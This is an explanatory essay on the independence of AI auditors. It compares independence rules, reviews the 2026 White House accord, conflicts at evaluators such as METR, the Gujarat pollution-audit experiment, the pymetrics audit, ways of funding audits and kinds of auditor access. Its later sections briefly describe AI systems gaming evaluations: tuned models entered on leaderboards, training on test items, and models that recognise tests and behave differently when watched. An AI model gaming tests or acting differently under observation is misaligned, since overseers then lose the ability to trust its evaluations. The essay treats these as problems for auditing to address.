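Several texts that apply to AI and online platforms now use the word "independent", but they attach quite different conditions to it.

| Text and whom it covers | What independence requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01: auditors of US public companies | The reasonable investor test; no financial interest in the client, success fees or banned consulting; gaps before certain job moves | The company still pays the auditor |
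| New York City's Local Law 144, with the city's 2023 rules: bias audits of automated hiring tools | "Objective and impartial judgment"; no part in using, developing or distributing the tool; no job with, or significant financial interest in, the employer or vendor during the audit | Jobs that end just before the audit or start just after it |
| Article 37 of the EU Digital Services Act: yearly audits of very large platforms and search engines | No conflicts of interest; no related non-audit services for 12 months before and after; no more than 10 years in a row; no success fees; no undue influence by the platform | Consulting on unrelated matters; staff who move between auditor and platform |
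| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: developers of the most capable models | Qualified outside evaluators who are independent of the developer; no retaliation against good-faith research on released models | Gaps between jobs; cases where a developer finds no qualified evaluator and may proceed without one |
| ISO/IEC 42006: bodies that certify AI management systems | Impartiality, building on the general standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bans consulting on management systems and sets a two-year gap for auditors who advised the client | Publication of the findings behind a certificate |
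| AEF-1: third-party AI evaluators | A check on employment; disclosure of ownership by the auditee's competitors | Recent jobs, pending offers, some personal ties and donors' stakes, according to Bak-Coleman |

New York's rules take the phrase about objective and impartial judgment from the SEC, but apply the ban on employment only "at any point during the bias audit". An auditor could finish a favourable report and start work at the vendor a few days later. The rule on involvement with the tool is stricter because it has no time limit, so someone who helped build the tool five years ago can't audit it today.

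Unlike the SEC's rule, Article 37 of the European platform law bans only non-audit services "related to the matters audited", so an accounting firm could audit a platform's handling of illegal content while earning far more from advising the platform on tax. Article 37 also requires the platform to give auditors access to relevant data and premises, which Rule 2-01 doesn't address. In finance, other rules give companies a reason to grant access, because an auditor who can't examine something important can't give a clean opinion, and public companies have to publish the opinion with their accounts. A drafter who copies only the independence clause from financial law therefore omits several of the protections that make it effective.

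In an unusual provision of the EU code, developers promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against researchers who test a released model in good faith and publish what they find. A ban on shareholding can't provide this protection. The code's weak point is its exception for a developer that has searched early enough and still found no qualified evaluator. A strict view of who is qualified would make this exception easier to use.

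AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one, and that an organisation's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A few added lines would close these gaps. His objection that AEF-1 can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators is harder to meet, because no code for evaluators can oblige an AI company to invite them back. A law could, as could a multi-year contract that the company can't end early.

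The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Forum also published an open letter, which more than 100 people signed. Under the minimum conditions, AI developers should not own or govern these evaluators, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control. These terms protect independence fairly well, although "significant" could allow a lot of business. Job moves between evaluators and developers are covered only by a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

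### Supervising the auditors

An auditor can't create all six conditions alone. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits would not make AI companies accountable unless someone also designed institutions to support the audits. It proposed an oversight board to accredit auditors and decide what they may see, and a national system for reporting harm from AI, which would help choose what to audit. It also proposed giving companies duties after an audit, so that they couldn't ignore a damaging report.

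An oversight board would weaken an AI company's control over an audit's scope and the auditor's access. If the board grants access, an auditor who publishes unfavorable findings has less reason to fear exclusion from the next audit. Incident reports would also weaken the company's control over scope. If fifty patients complained about a hospital's chatbot, the company would find it harder to direct the auditor to a different product.

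Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, with the main findings published so that other experts could review them. They also said that people should know when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and that those most likely to be harmed should take part in the audit. They wanted a standard way to report harm and a formal process for evaluating auditors, which might include accreditation.

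Caution about accreditation is sensible. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors and lets a regulator revoke the licences of dishonest ones. But established firms find licensing rules easiest to satisfy, and *Gender Shades* exposed the failures of commercial face analysis even though neither of its two researchers had a licence. Accreditation works better as a condition for audits required by law than for criticising a product.

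Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor who accepts the narrowest scope. No such body yet oversees the audits that the largest US developers have promised.

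### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

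The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and will empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will make its own assessment of the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

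The plan resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added, and it goes beyond the usual practice of 2025, when companies mostly commissioned tests of particular models. The reporting line to independent directors makes it harder for managers to bury a finding. But the directors serve the company too, and none of the four promises commits a company to publish the auditor's report, so the hospital might learn only that an audit took place.

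The accord also lets the companies set the criteria. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Facebook's managers had the same advantage when they wrote the assertions that PwC checked.

On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, took xAI's place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what was agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

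The order of these dates could create a conflict. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so the auditor may have to agree on a scope without knowing what the standards require. With little to examine in January, the auditor might also be asked to help write the standards, and would then be reviewing their own advice. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as saying the team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety". Day-to-day monitoring is part of running the company's controls, which the SEC's rule would keep separate from auditing them. The statement may just be loosely worded, but the contracts should specify whether the auditor will do this monitoring.

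Desai, whose firm Schellman assesses companies' security and AI controls, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Tom Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) makes the related criticism that AI companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, calls for rules partly because they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

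Some of these critics have a financial interest in strict standards, which would bring work to firms that already meet them. Schellman provides the kind of accredited AI assurance that Desai recommends, as Desai's article discloses, and the Federal News Network commentator also audits for a living. This is a reason to be cautious about their preferred remedies, such as accreditation, but it doesn't weaken the complaint that the accord lacks a definition, which anyone can check by reading its two pages.

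### Experts with ties to AI companies

Strict independence rules can exclude knowledgeable auditors, because many of the people who best understand advanced models learned their skills at the companies that build them. Those companies pay their staff partly in shares, which former employees may find hard to sell if the company is private. A rule that excluded anyone who owns shares in an AI company, recently worked at one or has a close relative there could leave auditors who are unlikely to find the problems they are free to report.

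METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has personal and professional ties to AI companies. According to Curi, one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also recently hired someone from Anthropic. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

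The SEC's rules generally bar someone from auditing a company while their spouse sits on its board. If AI evaluators followed these rules, an investigator whose spouse joined OpenAI's board after an audit could not work on another audit of the company while the spouse remained on the board. The appointment would not normally disqualify the finished audit. Rules for AI would also need to cover appointments under discussion, for the same reason that they need to cover job offers.

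Critics of METR and similar groups also worry about opposite biases. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies, which would mean a low r. Others object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement whose members often regard advanced AI as a grave danger, which would suggest a high f. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects more broadly that many of the Forum's members rely on the same philanthropic money and share personnel with one another and with the industry. If so, favourable reports from several members may be worth less than they appear, for the same reason that reports from auditors with similar models are.

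Whether expertise is worth a loss of independence depends on how many problems each auditor finds and reports. In the earlier example, a clean report from an auditor who found 70% of serious problems but reported only half of them raised the hospital's confidence from 87.0% to 90.7%. Suppose strict rules require replacing this auditor with one who has no ties, reports everything and has the same rate of false alarms, but finds only 40% of problems. A clean report would then raise the hospital's confidence to 91.3%, slightly more than before. If the conflicted expert reported 80% of findings, the figure would be 93.5%. The two auditors' clean reports would be equally informative if the expert reported about 57% of findings. The hospital can judge an auditor's expertise from past work much more easily than it can judge how often the auditor keeps quiet.

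The mildest compromise is to let experts with conflicts of interest take part if they disclose them. Readers must then decide how much to discount the findings, which is hard to judge. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Disclosure is still better than secrecy for a regulator who can act on it, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

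Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also suggest that auditors without enough expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. A firm with no ties to the company could lead the audit and write the report, and a former employee of the company could help design the tests. This arrangement protects r once the former employee has shared a finding. It does less for d, because the former employee could still steer the team away from an awkward test. Someone else should therefore choose part of the test plan.

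Financial auditing also compromises on whom its independence rules cover. The SEC's ban on owning a client's shares applies to the accounting firm, the people working on the audit, their supervisors, certain other partners, and the immediate families of these people, but not to every employee of a large firm. An AI evaluation group could similarly keep a researcher who owns Google shares off its audits of Google but let them audit Anthropic. The shares might still create a conflict of interest, because Google competes with Anthropic. A small group may not have enough people to do this.

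Standards for AI auditors could remove many conflicts of interest now without any loss of expertise. They could ban success fees, staying on an audit after the company offers the auditor a job, and auditing a filter the auditor designed. Past employment is different because the same job creates both the expertise and the conflict. The SEC lets a client's former employees join the client's audit firm but bars them from working on audits of the period when they worked for the client. An AI audit firm could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer test OpenAI's new models, but not those the engineer helped to build.

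## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most of these rules still let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. A ban on success fees stops the company from paying more for a good report, but the company can still hire someone else next year. Suppose an auditor charges an AI company $500,000 a year whatever the result. If an unfavourable report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, publishing it would cost the auditor an expected $200,000 in next year's fees alone. The auditor therefore has a reason to let r, the reporting chance, fall.

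Evaluators who take no money from AI companies, such as METR, face similar pressure because they need a company's consent to see its next model. Even if the company makes no threats, a reputation for leniency brings in work when companies can choose who evaluates them.

### An experiment with pollution audits

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

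In practice, plants shopped around. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The auditor in Federal News Network made a similar complaint, that careless competitors undercut careful ones.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants in 2009 and 2010:

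- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors for accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

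Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting them. The table compares the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
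| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row is a rough calculation from the other figures. It assumes that the engineers' measurements were correct and that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. On those assumptions, a favourable reading had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one.

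In the old reports, auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles. The engineers found only 19% of plants there. An auditor who hasn't taken a measurement has to make up a reading, and one just below the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm tended to report more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

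About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

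The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants slightly over the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. Honest audits gave a plant a reason to clean up mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them.

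### What the experiment cannot separate

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, just as the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time.

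Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors paid a higher flat fee could pocket the extra money, or a plant could pay them on the side for a good report. Backchecks would be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win business. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't expect the same result.

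A pollution reading is also easier to check than most findings about AI, because a second engineer who samples the same chimney should get a similar number, and the law sets the limit. AI auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Bias without dishonesty

Some of Gujarat's auditors invented numbers, but in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argue that the problem in accounting is usually less deliberate. Accounting involves many judgement calls, and people tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports the conclusion they want, so an auditor can sincerely reach a judgement that favours the client.

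In one study, 139 professional auditors judged a company's accounting in several ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that they had been hired by another company doing business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounting. No money was at stake and the client was imaginary, so imagining themselves on one side seems to have been enough to sway their judgment.

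Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) then tested whether people in such roles privately hold less biased views. Participants estimated a company's value on behalf of its buyer or seller, and also gave a private estimate that could earn them money if it was accurate. The private estimates leaned the same way as the public ones, which suggests that participants believed their own biased figures.

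If this is right, appeals to integrity won't help much, because auditors already believe they are being honest. Paying for accuracy may also work less well than it did in Gujarat, where a second measurement could expose a false one. Suppose a safety filter fails on one dangerous request in fifty. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may sincerely consider this a minor weakness, and a second auditor repeating the test would only confirm the failure rate. The evidence comes from short exercises, though, without the colleagues, reviewers and potential lawsuits of a real audit.

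*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 real audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the finding about repeat visits suggests that familiarity can also make auditors more lenient, whoever pays them.

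Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but that the gap disappeared afterward. Standard & Poor's ratings rose mainly for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker borrowers, where a conflict of interest should matter most.

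Strobl and Xia (2011) found a similar pattern when they compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. According to Duflo and colleagues, the two ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Reputation and lawsuits

Some evidence is more encouraging. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) studied about 2,000 changes in bond ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's, looking for signs that the agencies delayed bad news to please issuers. They concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis (2000) found that the largest US accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that provided a larger share of the local office's income. A big client brings in more fees, but a failed audit of one also does more damage to the firm's reputation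 and invites bigger lawsuits.

Even in Gujarat, there were some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. This obviously didn't keep the market honest.

Concern for reputation deters careless auditing only if somebody eventually discovers the auditor's mistakes. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* gives the example of Wirecard, a payments company whose auditor, Ernst & Young, missed an alleged $2 billion fraud and suffered for it publicly. A biased hiring algorithm is less likely to produce such a scandal, because it rejects people one at a time and a rejected applicant can't see how it treated everyone else. The company that uses it won't go bankrupt, and unless the contract says otherwise, an auditor who approved it wouldn't normally share the liability.

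Fear of damaging their reputation only partly deters AI auditors from careless work. If a model helps someone carry out a major attack, the public may well ask who audited it. But if a hospital's chatbot gives slightly worse advice to some patients, nobody may connect the harm to the audit. Reputation is also a limited safeguard against very rare disasters, because a careless auditor could collect fees for years before one occurred.

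### The audit of pymetrics

Researchers who accept a company's money can still write protections for their independence into the contract. One of the best-documented attempts was for an audit of pymetrics, a firm that sold employers computer games for screening job applicants. Its models compared applicants' play with that of the employer's best staff and recommended the closest matches.

The company claimed that all its models met the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group must be at least 80% of the pass rate of the highest-scoring group. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should pass.

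In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University in Boston audited pymetrics, which paid for the audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) explains why the team accepted the money. They knew that payment would raise doubts about their objectivity. But if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people with another source of income could do them, and the graduate students on the team would have worked for nothing.

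Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit, as a research grant. Under the contract, the company could not edit the findings or limit their publication, except to remove confidential information or briefly delay publication to file a patent. If the findings were negative, pymetrics would have 30 days to start fixing the problems, and the report would describe its fixes. The researchers kept their tests secret from the company throughout the audit and put the contract and budget online.

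Some of the terms were weaker than they first appear. Wilson and colleagues say that they received all the money before delivering their findings, so that payment couldn't depend on the result. The contract allowed that order but didn't guarantee it, because the last third of the fee was due up to 30 days after the project ended and the team could report before then. Either side could also end the contract on 90 days' notice. The lead researcher had to promise not to work for a competitor of pymetrics, which protected the company's secrets but didn't rule out a future job at pymetrics itself.

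The team had far more access than most outside auditors. They read the source code and examined working files from seven client projects, including the full data for one. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data, as a dishonest client might, and failed. Nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics employee from releasing a model without testing it for bias. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team considered reasonable. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits of the audit.

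### What critics said

Those limits are the audit's main weakness. Before starting, the researchers agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, although *Gender Shades* had found its largest errors in such a combination. US hiring guidelines don't require companies to test these groups. Wilson and colleagues say pymetrics was interested in testing them but faced legal risks if it chose a less accurate model as a result.

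The audit also didn't cover whether the games identify good workers. Wilson told HR Brew (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022) that he didn't feel qualified to judge this because he isn't a cognitive scientist. The omission matters a lot to an employer, because a program that picked applicants by lottery would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule too. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) cites the pymetrics audit as an example of how audits often cover only a narrow range of concerns that the developer has set in advance.

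Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the chief executive. According to a footnote, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The researchers had also written a separate report without any company authors. Even so, because the auditors shared credit for the paper with the company they audited, a reader could reasonably wonder how independent the auditors were.

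The paper appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey of that community, one participant wanted stricter funding disclosure and a clear statement that the conference "is not an auditing organization". The published comment doesn't mention pymetrics, so it may have been about industry influence in general.

Brookings was more positive, especially compared with an audit of HireVue, another hiring company. HireVue's auditor, a consultancy, looked at the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but didn't analyse the company's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Each auditor took money from the company it audited, but the academics had other income, while the consultancy depended on clients. This fits the idea that financial dependence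 weakens audits, although two cases are too few to establish it.

Another research team decided against cooperating with the companies it audited. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), researchers bought about $3,000 worth of subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal, two services that infer job applicants' personalities. A week into the work, Humantic AI noticed and offered to collaborate. To avoid a conflict of interest, the team declined, giving up the chance to see the underlying data and models. Unlike the Northeastern team, it couldn't read the source code, but nobody could tell it which questions to leave out. Even without that access, it showed that Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores depending on the file format.

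The pymetrics contract gave the researchers fairly strong protection to report what they found, but less freedom to choose what to examine. That restriction probably limited the audit's value more than the payment did.

### Other ways to pay for AI audits

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies currently fund AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI audits in 2025 or 2026. The White House accord keeps the usual arrangement, in which each of the six companies hires its own auditor. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

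A regulator could assign the auditors. The company might still pay a standard fee, but it couldn't reward leniency with another contract. The audits needn't cost more than they do now, though the regulator could also pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat. That team would need the same version of the model, so the company would have to preserve it.

The main obstacle to assigning auditors at random is that there are too few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of evaluation, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI. A random draw from such a small pool could easily pick someone without the right skills. Auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work, so assignments might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues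 suggest the same for financial audits.

Companies could try to capture the regulator instead of the auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that well-resourced companies can shape the criteria and institutions of auditing, including by influencing which auditors get privileged access. A company that helped decide which auditors were approved could influence its audit without choosing its own auditor.

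**A levy could fund audits from a common pool.** If each of the six companies in the accord had two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each, the total would be $12 million. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $2.4 million. These are minimum figures, since an AAL-2 audit could cost well over $1 million, but they are small sums for companies of this size. US financial regulation already has a similar arrangement, in which public companies and brokers pay fees to support the PCAOB and the SEC approves its budget.

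Whoever controls the pool could misuse it. An industry body might favour lenient auditors, and a government could cut the budget after an awkward report. A levy also leaves part of the problem unsolved if companies still choose which auditors receive the money.

**Insurers could require and pay for audits.** AI companies would ultimately cover the cost through their premiums. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to want an accurate audit. But insurers also compete for customers, and one that required a rigorous audit might lose business to one that didn't. Insurers also care only about losses they would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer has little financial reason to investigate whether a model could cause $50 billion in damage. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural sponsors of audits, though two of the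 paper's many authors work for a company that insures AI.

**Customers could pay.** A group of hospitals, for example, could hire an auditor to examine a model before any of them bought it. The hospitals' interests are closer to those of patients than the AI company's are. But a hospital that didn't contribute could still read the report if it became public. Rating agencies had this problem when they charged investors, and a common explanation for their switch to charging issuers is that photocopiers had made ratings too easy to share. The hospitals would also need the AI company's permission to see anything beyond the product.

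Philanthropists already pay for some AI auditing. This costs the AI company nothing, and the auditor is not under pressure to win the company's next contract. But the auditor then depends on donors, who may have strong views about AI or investments in it, and who can lose interest. Donations also cannot oblige a company to give auditors access.

**Governments can employ auditors directly.** According to Brundage and colleagues, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far less. The £66 million funds the whole institute, not only audits. Government testers don't need AI companies as clients, but their access can still depend on the companies' cooperation, and they may not be independent of politicians.

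The US institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a recent example. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. The request doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result. But the White House's credibility depends partly on an accord with the companies whose models the centre evaluates, so it might not welcome a finding that one of them was breaking its promises.

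The accord could still provide a modest trial of a better system. Six companies are too few for an experiment on the scale of Gujarat's, but each audit will contain many tests. An outside body could choose the auditors for three of the companies, and a separate team could repeat a random sample of tests at all six without warning the auditors which ones. The team could then at least measure how often the auditors' results were too favourable. Gujarat's regulator had been receiving audit reports for more than a decade before anyone checked them this way.

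## What the auditor must be able to see and test

When engineers in Gujarat doubted a pollution reading, they could sample the same chimney again. An AI auditor often can't recheck a result without the company's help, because the model runs on the company's computers, the test results are in its files, and the people who know what went wrong are its employees. Even if a regulator assigned the auditor at random and paid the whole fee, the detection chance d would stay low if the company only let the auditor chat with the product.

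### Kinds of access

Access to an AI system comes in roughly four kinds, and an auditor may have several at once.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's answers, as a customer would see them | Measure how often the model fails on chosen requests | The cause of a failure, and failures on requests nobody tried |
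| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Also, for example, the model's written reasoning, or a version without safety filters | Tell the model's behaviour apart from the filters' | The calculations behind the reasoning |
| Full weights ("white-box") | The numbers that make up the trained model, with freedom to run, examine and retrain it | Search systematically for failures, and look for abilities that training has covered up | How the company trained the model and how people use it |
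| Documents, logs and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training records, internal test results, records of real use, interviews | Check claims about what the company did, and design better tests | Anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a system. One problem is that an auditor limited to queries learns only about the requests they try. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. An auditor who sends 1,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, but if the chatbot handles 100,000 requests a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers daily. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate how a small change to a request would alter the answer, and use that to search for requests that cause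 failures.

An auditor who can only query a chatbot also can't tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it, which matters if the company later loosens the filter. And a model that has learned to refuse may still have the dangerous knowledge. An auditor with access to the weights can test for this by retraining the model slightly and seeing whether it starts to answer, as it might if a thief or a customer retrained it.

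Casper and colleagues consider access to documents and staff just as important. An auditor who learns that the training data contained few patients over 80 knows to test the system on that age group first. Records can also help trace a failure to its source, whereas a list of bad answers gives engineers little help in fixing them.

Queries are still the right kind of access for testing an assertion about what customers experience, and *Gender Shades* needed nothing more. Some assertions require more than the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the download doesn't include the company's incident log. Casper and colleagues also recommended that auditors disclose what access they had, which takes little effort and would help readers of any report.

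When that paper appeared, outside audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on queries. Most outside evaluators still relied mainly on queries at the end of 2025, but a few have since been given much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

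### How an honest test can mislead

An auditor can run a test correctly and report it truthfully but still tell readers almost nothing if the company made the choices that determined the result.

The auditor should choose the sample. Suppose an auditor asks for 500 customer conversations and the company exports them from its best-run product because that product has the tidiest records. Nobody has cheated, but the auditor learns little about the other products. The auditor should first get a list of everything the company has, check it against another source, such as billing records, and then draw the sample. The auditor should also choose whom to interview, because managers tend to suggest people who agree with them.

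The company also supplies the model being tested, which may differ from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The votes were genuine, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation instead of the model it had released to the public. When the site ranked the released model, it came far lower.

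A mismatch can also be innocent, because companies change their models often. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that supplying a near-identical version and complete records of the original test is often difficult. An auditor can guard against the worst mismatches by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of the questions there.

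Time limits lower the chance of finding a fault more than readers may realise. If an auditor has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day, that chance rises to 34% over four days, 65% over ten and 96% over thirty. In practice the later days probably yield less, since testers find the easy faults first. If a report states only that "external experts found no serious problems", readers can't tell whether the audit lasted four days or thirty.

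A model may also have been trained on the test. A company could teach its model to refuse the exact 1,000 dangerous requests an auditor uses, and the model might still answer the same requests when they are reworded. A developer can also train on a test by accident, because models are trained on text from the web, where many tests and their answers are available. Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing new problems in the style of a popular public test. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the most advanced models did about equally well on both sets.

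Auditors can write fresh questions and keep them private, but once they send them to a model on the company's servers, the company may have a copy. A careful auditor would get the company to promise not to train on the questions, and would still write new ones for the next audit.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly until it was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Laboratories had measured the exhaust correctly for years, but researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

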